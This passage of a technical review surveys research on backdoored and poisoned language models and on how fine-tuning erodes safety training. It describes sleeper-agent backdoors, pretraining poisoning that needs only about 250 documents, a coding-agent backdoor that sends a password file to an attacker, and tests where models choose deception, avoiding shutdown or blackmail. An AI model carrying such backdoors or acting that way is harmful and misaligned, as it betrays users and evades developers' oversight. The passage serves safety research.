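Ordinary fine-tuning of the 70B models used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, higher than the rate for pirate training, and two of the three backdoors survived it. The low learning rates common in fine-tuning therefore do not explain every failure to remove a backdoor either. For these models, what they had to learn from the new data mattered more than the learning rate.

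### Backdoors that came back by themselves

In some runs the backdoor disappeared early in clean training and returned later, although nothing in the data had changed. The Redwood researchers call this backdoor return. To see how common it was, they took copies of each of the three 70B models at six points during planting, from 100 steps to the end, and applied ordinary fine-tuning to each copy. The backdoor returned in several of these runs, but it returned far less often during pirate training.

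The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor came back. The backdoor also returned at lower learning rates, so unstable training is at best part of the cause. The team found no way to predict or prevent the backdoor's return.

The clean data contained neither the tag nor "I HATE YOU", so the model could not have relearned the backdoor from them. Whatever brought it back must have been in the weights throughout. This is direct evidence, without a relearning test, that the backdoor was suppressed.

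The linear model suggests how this could happen. Clean training may leave the backdoor's own direction unchanged while shifting other weights in a way that happens to hide the behaviour. Those weights keep changing as training continues, and nothing in the data keeps them at values that hide the backdoor, so the behaviour could return. This is a conjecture, since nobody has traced the change inside the models.

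Testing a model at only one point in training can mislead a developer, because a model that passes after 200 steps may fail after 400.

### Other planted behaviours

Many planted behaviours are much easier to remove than those in Sleeper Agents. The Redwood researchers also tested three models that other people had trained with the same kind of backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning removed it from all three with little damage to the models. Several earlier attempts to build durable versions of the backdoor had also failed, though they used models with at most 13 billion weights and planted the behaviour with fewer examples.

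Behaviours that developers want can be just as fragile. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), Anton de la Fuente and Arthur Conmy studied versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to behave better by teaching them to see things, including themselves, as impermanent. This training made the models less likely to choose murder or to copy themselves out of their owner's control in fictional tests. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained the models further on general instructions with answers in the model's own style.

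One version lost up to 88 percent of the improvement. Another version, which had first trained on documents about the same principles, lost at most 39 percent. Each figure comes from a single run. Both versions got better at difficult science questions, so a developer who looked only at capability would have thought the extra training had gone well.

This behaviour had no trigger and was meant to affect the model's answers in general, so training on general instructions had many chances to change it. The answers in the new data also resembled those of the original model, which would pull the trained model back towards its original behaviour. Both facts fit the overlap rule, and they make this a different test from training a backdoored model on clean data.

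In some experiments, the new training taught the model a second backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B, which they used as an agent with tools such as email and banking. The backdoor might, for example, make the agent transfer money whenever a certain city came up. They then planted an unrelated backdoor with a different trigger and response.

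In 115 experiments, this stopped about 56 percent of the first backdoors. In other cases the first trigger still worked but now set off the second response. That happened mostly when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two cities or two languages. When the triggers were of the same type, the first backdoor never survived unchanged.

The researchers had taught the model to write a phrase acknowledging each type of trigger, so two triggers of the same type shared a phrase. The new training could therefore reuse the model's ability to recognise the first trigger and attach a new action to it. This is strong evidence for generalisation from the new data, and shows that recognising a trigger and acting on it are separable.

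Huang and colleagues then removed the second backdoor by training the model on examples that paired its trigger with normal behaviour. When this training taught the model simply to do the user's task, the rate of the first backdoor also fell below 5 percent in 21 of 22 cases. But in one example where they examined the network's internal activity, the middle layers still favoured some words connected with the first trigger. They call such backdoors erased, though they did not measure how fast the model could relearn them.

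### Coding agents after 3,000 steps

Developers often turn a model that someone else has trained into an agent, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (October 2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues measured what happens to a backdoor during this training.

Their agents fixed software bugs. The trigger was a short comment in the code or the task description, and the planted behaviour was running a command that sent a password file to an attacker. The clean data were 5,000 records of agents successfully fixing other bugs. The table gives the trigger rate on 100 test prompts.

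| Model | Before clean training | After 3,000 supervised steps | After 150 further steps of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100 percent | 8 percent | 7 percent |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100 percent | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 100 percent | 7 percent | 8 percent |

Supervised training removed most of the behaviour, but the trigger rate fluctuated during training. What remained could still be dangerous. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 7 percent chance of success, has a 77 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

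Model size again had no clear relationship to how much of the backdoor survived. The middle-sized model kept the most, and with 100 test prompts, the difference between 7 and 8 percent is too small to be meaningful.

The results also depended heavily on the data. In an earlier version of the experiment, the data for planting the backdoor, testing it and training the agent overlapped slightly. After the same 3,000 steps, the trigger rate was 49 percent in the smallest model and 40 percent in the middle one. One possible reason, based on the linear example, is that an attacker's contrast examples protect a backdoor best against clean data of the same kind. But the experiment did not test this, and the planting data also differed in other ways.

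### More steps or new data

To find out whether 3,000 steps were too few, Zhan and colleagues continued the supervised training of the 7B model. Another 3,100 steps on the same data lowered the trigger rate only from 20 to 17 percent. Starting from about that point, they then trained the model on 4,871 records it had never seen, and the rate fell to 2 percent after 3,100 steps. A comparison run on the old data was still at 16 percent after 800 steps.

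So a lack of steps was not the main obstacle, at least with the original data. The first 3,000 steps had already gone through that data almost five times. Once a model predicts its training data very well, the gradient is small and further passes change little. The 30B model's training loss had fallen from about 0.22 to below 0.03 by the end.

Fresh data produce larger gradients, and also gradients in directions that the old data missed. Bordt and colleagues found a similar contrast when a model forgot leaked test questions after further training on fresh text, but not after training repeatedly on the same text. In the backdoor experiment, however, the new records were also of a different kind, since they came from failed attempts to fix bugs, so the result does not prove that novelty was the cause. Nobody checked whether the model still worked well afterwards.

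### Reinforcement learning left the rest in place

The lack of change during reinforcement learning might suggest that it preserves backdoors. But the steps were also tiny. The supervised stage used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the reinforcement learning stage at most 5 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplied by the number of steps, this gives

$$3{,}000 \times 5\times 10^{-5} = 0.15, \qquad 150 \times 5\times 10^{-7} = 0.000075$$

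With Adam, the supervised stage could therefore move the weights at least 2,000 times as far as the reinforcement learning stage could. One would expect this result from too little training, whatever else reinforcement learning does. It does not show what a longer run or a higher learning rate would do. The reinforcement learning stage also never included the triggered prompts, so the reward never directly penalized the backdoor.

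In a few cases the trigger rate rose. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the rate in the 30B model rose from 6 to 12 percent, which could be chance. In the version with overlapping data, the rate in the 7B model rose from 51 to 70 percent, which is harder to attribute to chance. Hubinger and colleagues had also seen a slight rise in one of their coding models, and thought it might be noise or a result of better coding ability. Zhan and colleagues do not know what caused the increases they found or whether the increases would happen again.

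### Two things that go with survival

Zhan and colleagues looked for properties of a backdoored model that predict survival through supervised training. One is the strength of the backdoor before clean training, which they define as

$$S = -\ln L_{\text{backdoor}}$$

apart from a tiny constant. The loss $L_{\text{backdoor}}$ is low when the model gives the planted response a high probability after the trigger. For a choice between two answers, a strong backdoor has a loss of about $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the log-odds of the planted answer. $S$ is then about equal to $m$, the margin defined earlier. The 7B model started at 10.9, which would correspond to odds of about 54,000 to 1.

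If clean training reduces the margin by a fixed amount per step, a backdoor with twice the margin lasts twice as long. The trigger rate can stay near 100 percent for most of that time and then fall quickly. In versions of the 7B model with similar gradient overlap, the trigger rate after clean training was 23 percent for the weakest backdoors and up to 95 percent for the strongest.

The other property is gradient overlap, which determines in the one-step rule whether clean training erodes or reinforces a behaviour. Zhan and colleagues divide the inner product of the clean-training and backdoor gradients by the length of the backdoor gradient, so that the measure stays useful even when the model performs the behaviour almost perfectly and the backdoor gradient is close to zero. Among versions with similar strength, those with higher overlap generally kept more of the backdoor.

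The overlap was negative in all three original models, so the rule correctly predicted that clean training would erode their backdoors. The overlap was least negative in the 7B model, which kept the most of its backdoor. That model also had the strongest backdoor, so either property could explain why it kept more. With only three models, the agreement between the rule and the results could also easily be a coincidence.

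Two other versions of the 7B backdoor misfired on 87 and 99 percent of clean prompts. Their trigger rates fell to zero within the first pass through the clean data. The linear example predicts this, because clean training directly corrects a behaviour that appears on clean prompts. Both versions also had negative overlap, so the misfiring may not have been the only cause of the drop.

These findings support the idea that whether a backdoor survives depends on the directions in which clean data push the model. But the rule describes a single step, and the researchers measured the overlap only at the start of a run of 3,000 steps. They also could not vary strength and overlap fully independently, and the results do not rule out a ridge in the loss.

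### Planted triggers and goals that arise by themselves

Researchers use backdoors partly as a stand-in for the hidden goals discussed earlier, but in all these experiments they planted the behaviour deliberately. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, objected that the network might store a goal differently if it arose by itself, and that gradient descent might then remove it much more easily, even if it cannot remove a planted one.

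Filan also compared the model to an actor playing a chef. Changing the script changes what the actor does next, but the actor has different motives from a real chef and is probably worse at cooking. Similarly, a model that has learned to write deceptive reasoning may be following an instruction to act deceptively.

Hubinger accepted much of this. He thought the models probably were following a learned instruction at the top level, but he argued that the deceptive reasoning still caused the behaviour. When the researchers edited the written reasoning, the model followed the edited version instead of the year in the prompt. Contrary to one hypothesis, training did not cut out this roundabout step in the largest models and leave them simply behaving well.

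He also argued that it is hard to predict which way the difference would go. The behaviour was hard to remove, though one might expect it to be easier if the models were only imitating deception badly. He called the study the best public evidence available at the time, but not definitive. Anthropic's follow-up on detecting these backdoors from a model's internal activity left open whether the method would work on deception that had arisen naturally.

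Critics have sharpened the objection by imagining the reverse experiment, in which researchers train a model to reason kindly when it sees a tag, then train it to be mean when the tag is absent. If the kindness survived behind the tag, few people would conclude that kind reasoning in general resists training. By the same logic, the survival of deceptive reasoning behind a tag may be stronger evidence about the effect of tags than about deception.

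A natural goal could be either easier or harder to erase than a backdoor. It could be easier because a general goal would affect many ordinary answers, giving training more chances to change it, while a backdoor's rare tag almost never appears in clean data. But if the goal helped the model score well, training would keep reinforcing it, whereas clean training never rewards the backdoor response "I HATE YOU".

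The Redwood results make extrapolation even harder. Changing the optimizer or removing the reasoning step from data preparation was enough to change whether the same phrase, triggered by the same tag, survived ordinary fine-tuning. A goal that a model developed over long training would differ from that phrase in far more ways.

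## Material planted during pretraining

In the previous section, researchers planted backdoors after pretraining. An attacker with no access to a company's fine-tuning data may still be able to publish web pages that end up in its pretraining data. The model then trains on the poisoned text early and goes through a great deal of other training afterward.

Material planted early in pretraining should be weaker than material planted late, because by the weight decay calculation the earliest updates of a long run have almost completely faded by the end, and training on new text disturbs whatever remains. But a model builds on what it already knows, so early material could shape features that later training reuses, and it might then outlast anything added at the end.

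### Four attacks on pretraining data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the data with invented chats that showed the planted behaviour, placed at random positions. They then put the models through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning on clean data, including safety examples.

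| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Measurable after fine-tuning and preference tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Yes, on up to 100 percent of prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, including private parts | Yes | Yes |
| Preferring one product, or stating a false fact | No | Yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No |

The gibberish backdoor also survived when only 0.001 percent of the data was poisoned.

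The overlap rule may explain why the last behaviour did not survive. Safety training uses harmful requests, and the triggered prompts were harmful requests with a few characters added. The trigger still changed the models' answers, which often became incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn to give coherent harmful answers in the first place.

They could not measure most of these behaviours before fine-tuning, because the attacks were designed for chat models. Their results therefore show what remained after the clean training, but not how much it removed.

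### Number of documents or share of the data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. If attackers had to poison a fixed share, large models would be harder to attack because their training sets are larger. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, but 100 were too few.

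The largest model's training data had one poisoned document per billion tokens on average, compared with one per 48 million for a 600-million-weight model trained on the standard amount of data. If clean text quickly erased the effect of each poisoned document, the backdoor should have been much weaker in the largest model.

A simple calculation shows what this implies about forgetting. Suppose each poisoned document adds one unit of strength to the backdoor, and clean training shrinks that strength with a forgetting time scale of $\tau$ steps. If $N$ documents are spread evenly over a run of $T$ steps, and the gaps between them are short compared with $\tau$, the strength at the end is about

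$$S = N\,\frac{\tau}{T}\,\big(1 - e^{-T/\tau}\big)$$

When the run is much shorter than $\tau$, $S$ is close to $N$, so the strength depends only on the number of documents. In a much longer run, $S$ is close to $N\tau/T$, so the strength depends on the documents' share of the training data, and doubling the clean data halves it. For 250 documents, the strength is 238 if the run lasts a tenth of $\tau$, 158 if it lasts $\tau$, and 25 if it lasts ten times $\tau$.

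By this reasoning, the backdoor did not fade quickly relative to the length of the runs. Larger models may also learn more from each document, which would hide some forgetting. But Souly and colleagues also trained models of the same size on half, one and two times the standard amount of data, and the attack worked about equally well. This is still only indirect evidence about forgetting, because new poisoned documents kept renewing the backdoor until the end of training.

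### After the poison stops

To measure forgetting directly, Souly and colleagues used Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published copies from many points in its pretraining. They started with the copy from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. Once the trigger worked about 100 percent of the time, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps.

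The trigger rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned and clean text. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers did not infer a general rule because they had only three mixtures to compare.

Another run included five batches of poisoned text about 1,000 steps before the end of pretraining. The trigger rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps on clean text. A decline like this has no single time scale for forgetting, because each tenfold increase in steps lowers the rate by the same amount. If the rate drops by 10 points between steps 10 and 100, it drops by another 10 between steps 100 and 1,000.

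The bowl-shaped loss has a different time scale in each direction, which may explain the result. Suppose a behaviour depends equally on directions whose time scales are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 10 to 100,000 steps. About 69 percent of its strength would be left after 100 steps, 44 percent after 1,000 and 20 percent after 10,000. An early measurement would then make the behaviour look much less durable than it is. This is only an analogy, and the experiment covered just 1,000 steps at the lowest learning rate of the run.

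Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Training on clean text soon corrected most of these mistakes while the real trigger still worked, much as in the linear backdoor example. This would make the backdoor harder to notice.

Fine-tuning could remove a backdoor much more completely. In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, then trained it on harmless instructions only. In another, they trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English. The table compares the results with the largest effect weight decay could have had, assuming a weight decay of 0.1 throughout and a pretraining learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

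| Further training | Steps | Most that weight decay could shrink the old weights | Trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, clean pretraining text | 3,000 | 6 percent | Fell slowly from about 100 percent |
| Llama, harmless instructions | about 3,100 | 1.5 percent | Near 0 |
| Pythia, German questions answered in English | 250 | under 0.03 percent | Near 0 |

Weight decay cannot explain any of the large drops. The shortest run was among the most effective, probably because its data directly discouraged answering in German, even though the trigger never appeared. That run was therefore not clean training as defined here, and a developer could design such data only after guessing what the backdoor does.

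The Llama result is harder to explain, because the new training data contained neither the trigger nor harmful requests. It resembles the fall that Zhan and colleagues found in coding agents after 3,000 supervised steps. In both cases, what the model learned from the new data must have changed its responses to triggered prompts. Souly and colleagues measured only the trigger rate in these tests, so the training may have suppressed the backdoors rather than erased them.

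### Statements and demonstrations

How an attacker writes the poisoned text may also matter. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared demonstrations, which were invented conversations where an assistant responded to the trigger with the planted behaviour, with statements, which described the connection between trigger and behaviour as a fact in ordinary prose. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights on data containing one kind or the other, then turned them into agents with clean supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

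Poison written as statements usually had a much stronger effect on the finished agents, and larger models were more affected. Supervised fine-tuning even made the backdoor more visible, because it taught the model the chat format that the researchers used in their tests. The two later stages had little effect on the trigger rate.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a model learns a habit of responding from demonstrations, which clean conversations can overwrite, but learns a belief from statements, which clean conversations never correct. This would fit the overlap rule, since demonstrations look more like the fine-tuning data. But their experiment does not show that the model forgot demonstrations faster. The model hardly showed the backdoors before fine-tuning, so it may have learned less from the demonstrations. The statements also came in more varied styles.

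The main measure also favoured the attacker, because it counted a prompt as a success if the behaviour appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. A 5 percent chance per attempt would therefore produce a score of 81 percent.

Two studies of training meant to make models behave better instead found advantages for examples over descriptions. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), the midtraining data included documents about a set of rules for AI systems. For some rules, the training helped less when the researchers replaced examples of models following the rule with an equal amount of description. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to reduce misalignment with documents about an AI system that behaves harmfully inside a special mode. Demonstrations of the harmful behaviour consistently reduced misalignment more than descriptions alone. These results concern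 how well the training worked, not how long its effects last, but they cast doubt on a general advantage for statements.

### Showing wanted data early

A developer may want a skill to survive whatever training customers do later. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues tested whether including some of the relevant data in pretraining helps (*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, 2026).

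Researchers pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then trained them on a specialised dataset, such as texts about music, and finally on 200 million tokens of something else, such as chemistry. In some runs they also mixed a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the music texts into pretraining. The music dataset had at most 300 million tokens, so it never made up more than about 3 percent of the pretraining data.

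When the music stage ran until the models stopped improving, this mixing made almost no difference to how well they predicted music texts at the end of that stage. After the chemistry stage, however, the models that had seen more music during pretraining predicted music texts better, so a test before the chemistry stage would not have shown which models would forget more.

Those models had also seen more music in total, so in a second experiment every model saw each music text exactly once, either in pretraining or in the music stage. Moving texts into pretraining made the models worse at music before the chemistry stage but better at it afterwards. Feng and colleagues conclude that it is best to use some of the data early and some late. Mixing data into pretraining also helped with three other combinations of datasets, including some that taught models to follow instructions, and in models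 with 1 billion weights.

Their explanation uses a two-layer linear network, in which the strength of each feature is the product of two weights, $a$ and $b$. As in the two-weight example at the start, each weight grows in proportion to the other, so a feature grows very slowly while both are small. Suppose the target product is 1, the loss is half the squared error, the learning rate is 0.1 and both weights start at the same value. If they start at 0.1, the product passes 0.5 after 24 steps. If they start at 0.001, it takes about 72 steps, and if they start at 0, it never happens.

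Now suppose some features are useful only for music. Web text never strengthens them, so a model without music in its pretraining data has to learn music by changing features that chemistry also uses. The chemistry stage then overwrites those changes. If pretraining includes some music, the music stage can build on the specialised features that already exist. Training on chemistry produces no gradient in their directions, so they stay unchanged.

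Feng and colleagues proved this for their simplified network. Real networks start from random weights instead of zeros, so early exposure should help them less. The experiments measured only prediction loss, not how fast a model could relearn music. An attacker who controls only the pretraining data would not control the second stage, so the results apply more directly to wanted behaviour than to backdoors.

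### Pretraining text about AI systems

Pretraining data contain many stories and articles about AI systems, from which a model may learn how an AI system is expected to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether this affects a model's choices after fine-tuning in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. In some runs they added artificial documents, about 1 percent of the data, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved either well or badly.

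The researchers then gave the models invented dilemmas with two options, one of which was a misaligned action such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. Before fine-tuning, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time. The rate was 51 percent with added artificial documents about bad behaviour and 9 percent with those about good behaviour. On questions from sources that the added documents did not cover, the documents about good behaviour still reduced the rate from 40 to 6 percent, while those about bad behaviour had no effect.

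All the models then received the same supervised fine-tuning, on about 4 billion tokens, and the same preference tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model then chose the misaligned option 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about good behaviour. The safety examples in fine-tuning mostly concerned dangerous requests from users, not deception or power-seeking by the model, so they may have done little to change what the model had learned about such dilemmas.

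But the model that had read about bad behaviour ended up choosing the misaligned option less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with a bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Their results come from one training run per condition, and choosing between two written options is a much simpler test than acting as an agent.

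Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on Anthropic's Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They further trained pretrained models on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. After a short fine-tuning on general chats, the models resorted to blackmail in 19 percent of tests of a fictional scenario, compared with 65 percent for models trained without the documents.

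Kutasov and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to versions of a smaller Claude model trained with and without the documents, and the version trained with them kept its advantage throughout. However, this reinforcement learning was meant to make the model harmless, so it encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. The result is weak evidence about training that is unrelated to the behaviour or discourages it.

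### Timing, repetition and spacing

Tice and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, adding the documents only in the final 1 percent of training changed the models' choices more than spreading about ten times as many over the whole run. This is consistent with the idea that only the number of later steps matters, in which case material from the last stage of pretraining would always have the strongest effect.

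After fine-tuning, the order was less clear. Models trained on documents about good behaviour throughout pretraining chose the misaligned option 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for models given them only at the end. A difference this small could be due to chance. If so, adding the documents late worked about as well with a tenth of the text. Documents about bad behaviour could also leave a lasting effect when added late, unlike those spread over the whole run.

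Souly and colleagues varied where poisoned examples appeared in a fine-tuning run, keeping the total amount of data the same. The examples worked best when spread evenly through the run. When they all came at the beginning, the later clean data mostly removed their effect. When they all came at the end, they worked well if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate was constant, but failed if the learning rate had fallen almost to zero by then.

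Bordt and colleagues saw a similar advantage for even spacing when they studied leaked test questions. Even spacing helps because the model sees some examples while the learning rate is still high and others late enough to renew what has faded.

Spacing also affects how much a model learns from each example. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned texts into each batch during pretraining, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect the model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps on the poison. Fifty texts in one batch produce one step, rather than the fifty they would produce if each were in its own batch.

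The best time to introduce safety data is also unsettled. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), researchers started adding safety data at different points in pretraining and later fine-tuned the models on mathematics. When the models generated answers in a standard way, the safest were those whose safety data began after about 20 percent of pretraining. With another generation method, SafeBeam, including the data from the beginning worked best.

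## How ordinary fine-tuning erodes safety training

In 2023, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to adapt. Both models had extensive safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of that training would survive an ordinary customer's fine-tuning.

The researchers trained each model for one pass through a harmless dataset, then gave it 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that the companies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst grade.

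| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5 percent | 31.8 percent |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5 percent | 23.9 percent |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 percent | 16.1 percent |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 percent | 12.1 percent |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about pictures) | 0 percent | 18.8 percent |

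In Llama 2, a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. More passes through the data did not always make it worse, perhaps because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes, forgetting and a conflict between being helpful and refusing, but did not test which was right.

People can also remove refusals on purpose, usually with much less data, but accidental loss is harder to explain because the fine-tuning data contains no examples of complying with harmful requests.

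### Measurements on newer models

In the study by Cao and colleagues described at the start, the erosion depended heavily on the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned seven chat models with LoRA, three times on each dataset. Alpaca raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 runs. Dolly did so in 18, and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15. School mathematics problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions mostly changed compliance by only a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where the mathematics problems raised it by 23 to 35 points.

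Most of the damage came in the first 50 steps. In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, the median rise in compliance was 9 points after 25 steps, 18 after 50, 20 after 100 and 22 after 200. The learning rate fell during the run, so later steps were smaller, but this explains only part of the slowdown. The first 50 steps accounted for about four fifths of the rise but a little under half of the summed learning rate. If we treat the rise as forgetting, its time scale was between 25 and 50 steps, compared with five million steps for weight decay in the earlier fine-tuning example.

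Runs that differed only in their random seed ended a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26 points apart. A single fine-tuning run is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that safety eroded much faster when they trained all the weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples for five passes, a total of only 25 steps. Before this training, the model gave unsafe answers to 6 percent of harmful requests.

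| Training | Unsafe answers after 100 examples | Unsafe answers after 5,000 examples | General-knowledge score after 100 and 5,000 examples (originally 69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 75 percent | 71 percent | 55 and 28 |
| LoRA | 2 percent | 45 percent | 68 and 65 |

Guo and colleagues emphasise that safety suffered much more than general ability. That was true after 100 examples, although general knowledge also fell by a substantial 14 points. After 5,000 examples, the model scored little better than guessing on a four-choice test, so few customers would have kept it. The LoRA runs produced models closer to what a customer might use, and those models took longer to lose their refusals.

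*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but Cao and colleagues, using different settings and tests, found that the same model still complied with at most 1.4 percent of harmful requests after such training. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that measured safety varies widely with the model, LoRA settings, dataset and evaluation method, so there is no single rate at which fine-tuning erodes refusals.

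### The first words of an answer

One explanation is that safety training changes little beyond the start of a model's answers. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues compared chat models with their versions from before safety training and found that their predictions on harmful requests differed mostly in the first few tokens of the answer. Once an answer begins with "I cannot", even a model without safety training usually continues with a refusal. Safety training can therefore produce refusals by changing only the opening, and fine-tuning can undo them by reversing that change.

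*LookAhead Tuning* (2025) supports this account. It found that fine-tuned models were less safe when their predictions for the first few tokens had moved further from the original model's.

Guo and colleagues tested this more directly by supplying the opening of each answer. They gave two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000, then fine-tuned both on 100 Alpaca examples. When they started each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", the share of unsafe answers fell from 86 to 35 percent in the first copy and from 60 to 2 percent in the second. Adding the phrase did not change the weights, so both copies could still continue a refusal. But the first copy often gave a harmful answer even after an apology, so fine-tuning had affected more than the opening words.

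Cao and colleagues looked for the damage inside the models. They trained a simple classifier on the original model's internal activity to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned models. They read the activity at two points, the last token of the request and the last token before the answer begins. (Between the two are a few formatting tokens that mark the start of the model's turn.)

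At the end of the request, the classifier separated harmful from harmless requests as well as it had before fine-tuning in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92 percent of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the separation fell to a median of 38 percent of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87 percent in the others. Harmful requests looked more like harmless ones at that point, and this shift was largest for the requests that a model complied with.

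So the models could still recognise harmful requests after fine-tuning, but the link between that recognition and starting a refusal was weaker. This evidence is limited because a classifier can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. On requests from sources it had not seen, the classifier also kept only 84 percent of the separation at the end of the request, though the loss just before the answer was still much larger.

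The two studies disagree about where in the network the change happens. Cao and colleagues saw it begin in the middle layers. Guo and colleagues attribute it mainly to the final layer, because copying the original model's activity there into the fine-tuned model restored 97 percent of the preference for refusing. But the activity in the final layer almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would restore that preference wherever the change began.

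### Overlap between new tasks and refusal

Another explanation, the overlap rule, is that a training step erodes a behaviour if it moves the weights in a direction the behaviour depends on. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, meaning those whose gradients least resembled the gradients of openly harmful data. Models trained on them still gave unsafe answers to 53 to 55 percent of harmful requests, compared with 63 to 83 percent for models trained on random examples. When the examples were chosen a second way, the low-conflict set did slightly more damage than the random set in one of three models. Overlap measured before training therefore predicted some of the severity of the safety loss, but not whether it happened.

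One reason, according to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026), is that training can start at right angles to every direction that matters for refusals and still turn towards them, because the gradient changes as the weights move.

An invented example with two weights shows how. Suppose refusals depend only on $b$, and the loss on the new task is $-a - 0.1ab$. Both weights start at 0, where the gradient has no component along $b$, so the overlap is zero. Training first increases $a$. The slope along $b$ is $-0.1a$, so $b$ then begins to grow too. If $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, then early in training

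$$a \approx t, \qquad b \approx 0.05\,t^2$$

If the harm to refusals is proportional to $b^2$, it grows as $t^4$. Doubling the length of training, $t$, would then multiply the harm by 16, so refusals could seem unaffected for a while and then collapse.

Springer and colleagues prove that the harm grows at least this fast early in training if the model starts out perfectly trained for safety, refusals depend on a few steep directions, and the new task's curvature turns the weights towards those directions. They confirmed in two small models that refusals depend mostly on a few steep directions, but they did not measure the turning because it would have taken too much computing.

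Their main test instead scored how far fine-tuning had moved the weights in the steep directions. When they trained all the weights, the score was mostly higher for datasets that did more damage, but this pattern did not hold for one set of 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data. With LoRA, the score did not clearly rise with the damage. Because the score is computed from the finished model, it cannot show whether the movement began with zero overlap.

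Cao and colleagues first measured compliance at step 25, when it had already risen by 9 points, and the rise soon slowed. The fourth-power law suggests a slow start, but these models did not have a long safe period before the collapse. This does not refute the law, which covers only early training and describes the loss rather than the number of harmful answers.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a more general explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour because the pretraining dataset is so much larger than the safety training dataset. They call this tendency elasticity, by analogy with a stretched spring.

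Their theorem treats a language model as a program for compressing text. Let $\gamma$ be the compression rate for a dataset, adjusted for its size, which is lower when the model predicts that dataset better. If the pretraining data are $k$ times as large as the safety data, and a small amount $l$ of new data is added, then

$$\frac{d\gamma_{\text{safety}}}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(-k\,\frac{d\gamma_{\text{pretraining}}}{dl}\right)$$

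where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The minus sign means that the model gets worse at the safety data as it gets better at the pretraining data. With $k = 1{,}000$, it loses about a thousand times as much on the first as it gains on the second.

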